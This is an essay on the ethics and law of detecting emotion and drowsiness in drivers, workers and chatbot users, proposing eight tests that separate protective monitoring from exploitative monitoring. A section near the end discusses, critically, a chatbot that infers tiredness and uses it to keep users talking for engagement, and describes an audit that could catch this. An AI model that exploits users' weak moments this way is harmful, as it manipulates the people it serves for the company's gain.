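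Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, divides the duties between the developer, who has to show that the system works, and the organisation that uses it. The organisation must fix the purpose in advance. Otherwise a bank that reads customers' faces to improve its service may later use the same data to judge their credit. It must also check whether the effects match the intention, because they can differ even when nobody has lied about the purpose. Ong imagines a school that buys software to improve its lessons, where individual teachers then start penalising pupils who seem inattentive, some of whom have attention disorders.

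*Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), from the international engineering association IEEE, covers technology that identifies, responds to or simulates "affective states". IEEE uses the term for cognitive states as well as emotions, so an engineer can apply the standard to boredom or inattention without first deciding whether they are emotions. While the working group was still writing the standard, its chair, Ben Bland, described its main concerns in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* They included meaningful consent, limits on how firms use the data, and a duty to explain to anyone affected how the system models feelings and acts on the result.

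Unions care most about what happens to workers after they are monitored. TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024), a draft law from the federation of British trade unions, would prohibit emotion recognition that works to the detriment of staff and let them complain to an employment tribunal. Employers would also have to consult staff before introducing high-risk systems and at least yearly afterwards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Law, AI and the workplace* (2024). *Management is installing new cameras in our trucks*, by the Teamsters reform group TDU, advises drivers to propose that no camera footage may count as evidence for discipline, which goes further than the word "solely" in the UPS contract. Rail Express' *Concerns raised over in cab surveillance proposal* reports that an Australian rail union was prepared to accept recorders in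 train cabs if investigators used them only for safety incidents. The unions have grounds for suspicion, as Boyd and Andalibi (2023), who examined patents for emotion recognition at work, quote one that suggests using the results for "laying-off underperforming employees".

The closest thing to a shared rule in these proposals is that data gathered to help people should not later be used against them. Most also recommend that the people affected know about the system and have some say in it.

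The tests differ on consent and on who has to benefit. Hernandez and colleagues want people to opt in before any measurement, which would let someone who endangers others refuse a drowsiness alarm. Ong weighs the benefits and harms to the person measured, and leaves it to public debate how to balance that person's privacy against everyone else's safety. The TUC would prohibit only detrimental use, whereas the AI Act bans inferring emotions at work whether or not it harms anyone. The Act's approach seems better for mood scores, because a driver who gets the worst routes may never learn that a score was the reason, and so would have no evidence to bring to a tribunal.

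### Eight tests

A combined set of tests can take hazard and necessity from the Commission, proof of effectiveness from the researchers, and concern about consequences from the unions.

1. A named physical hazard. Whoever runs the system must say which injury it should prevent, because a word as loose as "safety" or "wellbeing" could justify monitoring anyone.
2. A proven link from the state to the hazard. If the state does not make the injury more likely, detecting it protects nobody.
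3. Accuracy that fits the consequence. A false alarm costs an alert driver a second if it sets off a chime, and a day's pay if it leads to a suspension.
4. An action that serves the person or the people in danger. The same estimate can stop a lorry or sell a loan.
5. The fewest recipients. Each person or company that receives the result is one more party that could profit from it.
6. No secondary use. A second purpose usually brings in someone whose interests differ from the driver's.
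7. No less intrusive means. If a firm can prevent the injury just as well without inferring anything about the person, the inference adds only risk.
8. A way to contest the result. Every detector makes mistakes, and the person it misjudges often has the best evidence of them.

By definition, protective detection requires a named hazard, a proven link, a helpful action and a ban on secondary use. An employer who also uses drowsiness alerts to set pay breaks that ban, and buying a better camera doesn't make up for it.

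The remaining four tests are matters of degree, and they should be stricter when the consequences for the person are worse. If only 29% of warnings are right, as in the motorway example, a chime can still be worth having, but a reprimand can't. A steering-based warning intrudes less than a camera, but it doesn't work in towns, so a city bus company could have a fair case for cameras. The evidence on phone calls can justify adding a dispatcher as a recipient.

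Restricting who receives the data hinders safety research. In *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, a report for Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator, industry participants wanted firms to pool data from their detectors so that everyone could learn faster. That is a reasonable aim, but firms could pool data without names by exchanging the number of alerts per route and hour.

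How people should be able to contest a result depends on the state being inferred. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) observes that existing ethical frameworks ask who protects emotion data and where firms may use the software, but not who has the final say about what a person feels. For anger, it is hard to see who could have the final say other than the person. But a drowsy driver may be the worst judge of their own drowsiness, and the alarm would be pointless if the driver could always overrule it. The dispatcher should therefore be able to order a stop first and hear the objection afterwards, with no loss of pay in the meantime.

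A system can fail a test without being exploitative. A watch that tells only its wearer "you seem sad" prevents no injury, so its maker can't appeal to safety, but nobody gains at the wearer's expense. Such a system needs a different justification, usually the person's free choice. Consent is a poor basis for monitoring by an employer, but it works well enough for a device that people buy for themselves and can stop using.

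### Ten uses compared

| Use | What decides it | Verdict | Current EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chime for a drowsy driver | Clear hazard, mild consequence | Protective | Compulsory in new vehicles |
| The same alert with a café's paid advertisement | The payment adds a second purpose | Not protective | Probably unlawful for the built-in system |
| Anger detection in a private car, for the driver only | Measuring the driving intrudes less | Not protective, but acceptable as a free choice | Legal, and usually high-risk |
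| Anger detection that informs an insurer | Someone else gains from the result | Exploitable | Legal in principle, subject to the GDPR |
| Fatigue scores that affect a bonus | The action does not stop a tired driver | Exploitable | No specific ban |
| Stress sensing during crane lifts | Whether stress causes errors in lifts | Protective if the firm can show the link | Legal under strict conditions |
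| A burnout wearable that reports to the employer | No specific hazard, and the wrong recipient | Exploitable | Banned |
| A burnout wearable that only the wearer can read | Nobody else gains | Acceptable as a free choice | Doubtful if the employer supplies it |
| A chatbot that keeps a tired user talking | The action serves the company | Exploitable | Banned only if the harm is significant |
| A chatbot that suggests sleep | Nobody gains, and usually no hazard | Harmless | Legal |

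### The café and the angry driver

A drowsy driver needs somewhere to stop, so a warning that shows the nearest rest area is more useful than a chime alone. The difficulty starts when a café pays the carmaker to appear in the warning, say €0.20 each time. In the example of 1,000 motorway trips, the system's 68 warnings would earn €13.60. A more sensitive system might catch 30 of the 50 sleepy drivers instead of 20, but also warn drivers on 20% of the other 950 trips. Its 220 warnings would earn €44, more than three times as much, while the share of warnings that are right would fall from 29% to 14%.

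This arrangement can go wrong even if the café never learns who was tired, because the carmaker earns money from false alarms and the EU's drowsiness test doesn't penalise them. To bill the café per warning, the carmaker would also have to count the warnings and send out the total, which the data clause for the built-in system most likely forbids. A flat yearly fee would avoid the count and weaken the incentive to give false alarms. The simplest solution is to list every rest area by distance and accept no payment.

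Anger in a private car involves a physical hazard, so a supplier could reasonably claim that detecting it prevents crashes. That justification fails mainly because measuring the gap to the vehicle ahead is less intrusive than inferring anger. An owner may still want a feature that plays calmer music after a bad day, which seems fine as long as the owner turned it on and the result stays in the car. Hernandez and colleagues would apply the same conditions to bystanders, so a passenger should be able to have the feature switched off.

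The AI Act applies in full to a mood-detection feature that only chooses music, but most of its duties do not yet apply to one that the carmaker builds in to prevent crashes. Carmakers therefore have a legal reason to describe mood detection as a safety feature, even though it does poorly on the safety tests.

### Pay, cranes and burnout

Tying a bonus to fatigue scores would give drivers a reason to sleep before a shift, and some probably would. But the bonus doesn't help a driver who is already nodding off, and it gives that driver a reason to wear sunglasses that defeat the camera. It also requires too much accuracy from the technology. Suppose a driver loses the quarterly bonus after five fatigue warnings in 50 trips. With a false alarm rate of 5% per trip, about 10% of drivers who are never sleepy would lose it anyway. If the camera misreads a driver's eyes and gives false warnings on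 20% of trips, that driver would lose it about 98% of the time.

The GDPR and the AI Act's high-risk rules for managing workers may limit this scheme, but no rule forbids it outright. The tests and the law differ most here, and the difference affects the kind of monitoring that employers use most. A firm that wants to reward rest could pay drivers for time spent parked after an alert. Some drivers would fake yawns to get paid breaks, but that is much less serious than hiding real drowsiness.

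Stress sensing for a crane operator is the hardest case to decide. The hazard is clear, since a badly judged lift can kill someone below, but the link between the sensor reading and that hazard is harder to show. The firm would need evidence that operators make more dangerous errors when the sensor reads high, not just general evidence that stress is bad for people. A single alarm threshold is also a problem because resting pulses vary widely. If one operator's resting pulse is 55 beats a minute and another's is 85, an alarm set at 110 goes off after a rise of 55 for the first and only 25 for the second.

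Participants in *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (2026), a study of people with autism or with intellectual and developmental disabilities, asked for thresholds set for each individual and for workers to control who sees the data. They imagined a device that would help a worker decide when to pause before a difficult conversation, rather than label the worker as anxious. A crane firm could adopt the same design by giving operators a wristband that buzzes during lifts and stores nothing, and by letting them halt a lift without giving a reason. The firm should first ask whether load limiters, wind limits and shorter shifts would work as well.

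In the crane case, the tests impose roughly the same requirements as the Commission. But if the operator's band detected fatigue instead of stress, the Commission's conditions would no longer apply, while the tests would stay the same.

A burnout wearable that reports to the employer fails the tests at the start, because burnout builds up over months without pointing to a particular injury on a particular day, and the employer who learns of it may have caused it. The AI Act also prohibits such a device. The Act and the tests may differ on a device that the employer pays for but only the wearer can read. Nobody gains at the wearer's expense, and Europe's data protection authorities have accepted fitness trackers on similar terms. But the Commission says without qualification that detecting burnout at work is prohibited, and the text of the ban applies regardless of who sees the result. The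 law seems too strict here, though it does mean that employees don't have to trust the employer's word that the data are private.

### The chatbot at one in the morning

A chatbot could infer that a user is tired from slower replies, more typing errors and the time of day. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover this. They would not apply even if the chatbot inferred sadness from the user's words, because, as *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) notes, they do not cover inference from text alone. The ban on manipulation could apply if the chatbot used the inference to keep the user talking, but one lost hour of sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm. Lost sleep every night for months would be a stronger case.

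The eight tests easily separate the two versions of the chatbot. If it responds to signs of tiredness by asking another intriguing question, it uses a weak moment to increase the company's usage figures. If it suggests going to bed, the only loss is a few minutes of use for the company. In most cases that suggestion prevents no physical injury, so it is kind rather than protective, but it becomes protective if the user has just mentioned driving home.

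Some people who can't sleep want company, and a chatbot that keeps talking because the user asked it to is not exploiting them. The test is whether it tries harder to prolong the conversation when the user shows signs of tiredness.

A chatbot trained to prolong conversations could learn that tired people respond well to certain questions, even if its developers never told it to look for tiredness and it never stored an estimate that anyone was tired. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) describes systems that respond to feelings as a side effect of how they work, without labelling the emotion. It argues that voluntary standards can help where legal definitions miss such systems.

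Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* presents IEEE 7014.1, which IEEE approved in February 2026 and which makes 29 recommendations for AI companions and assistants. These include avoiding "engagement tricks" and designing for wellbeing rather than time spent in the app. The standard is voluntary, but the lab, which supported its development, hopes courts will cite it as evidence of reasonable design.

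A developer could also train the system to make no prediction when it is unsure, as *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* proposes for software that forecasts emotions. The method puts a statistical limit on the average error across conversations, but not on how often the predictions the system does make are wrong, which is what matters to the person affected.

### Who checks what a system is for?

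A haulage firm could pass several of these tests with a written statement that names the hazard, cites the research on sleepy drivers and promises to use the alerts only to get tired drivers off the road. Nobody outside the firm could tell whether the promise was true, and a driver who gets fewer shifts rarely learns why. This is the most serious objection to any rule based on purpose, because the firms with the most to hide will write the most convincing statements.

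EU law depends heavily on such statements of purpose. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission says that classification under the AI Act's list of uses depends on the intended purpose as the provider defines it. The Commission would still assess a system as a whole if a provider had split it into harmless-looking modules, and adding a human reviewer does not change a system's purpose. But a provider that leaves the worst use out of its description is harder to catch. IEEE's working group saw a similar danger in its own project. In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), it worried that guidance too open to interpretation might have little force or serve as "ethical whitewashing".

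Technical testing can help show whether a system is reliable and fair, but not whether it will be used to protect people or exploit them. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took emotion recognition software from an art installation, where it altered a film according to the viewer's expression. They rebuilt it and assessed it with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original data held too little information about race and age to show whether the software was fair, and testing found further problems with its consistency and documentation. The team fixed these problems, and the improved version met the criteria they checked. However, they covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness, and they were assessing their own system. The same software could also be used on job applicants,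 and its test scores would be just as good.

The best reply to the objection is that an inspector can check some of the tests without trusting anyone, because they concern what a system can do. If a drowsiness alarm cannot store or transmit its results, the owner's intentions hardly matter, because the owner has nothing to misuse. Regulators should therefore turn promises into design limits wherever they can. Such limits settle the questions of recipients and secondary use for the van's built-in warning, and they would do the same for the crane operator's wristband.

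It cannot settle them for a system that has to alert somebody, such as a dispatcher. For those systems, inspectors can look at outcomes, as Ong recommends. Suppose that in a firm with 40 drivers, the ten with the most alerts lost 12 shifts last quarter, or 1.2 each, while the other 30 lost nine, or 0.3 each. The gap would not prove that the manager had punished drivers for their alerts, since the firm might have had good reasons to take tired drivers off night runs. But the manager would have to explain it, and could do so easily if those drivers had received day shifts instead.

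This check needs a record of alerts, but a firm that follows the tests would have deleted it. Drivers could keep their own records and pool them through a union or works council, so that the history stays with the people it concerns.

An auditor can test a chatbot by running the same conversation many times in two versions, one with a lively user and one with a user who makes more typing errors, replies slowly and mentions the late hour. If the chatbot does more to prolong the conversation with the tired user, it fails the test regardless of the company's stated purpose.

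Outsiders who take part in oversight can also notice problems that a firm would rather overlook. RMT's *Train Driver in Cab Attention & Alertness Monitoring Device* describes a British trial of fatigue cameras in train cabs, which paused after the equipment gave false readings and then resumed more gradually. A steering group that includes the rail regulator and two unions meets monthly to monitor the trial. RMT, one of the unions, joined only after complaining that it had not been invited, and it still opposes cameras in cabs.

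Some uses will escape both kinds of inspection, such as a small firm's dashboard camera that sends clips to the owner's phone. Drivers can't tell which owners are honest, but distrusting all of them would be unfair to the honest ones. Owners should therefore have to show why they need the clips when a message saying "call the driver" would do.
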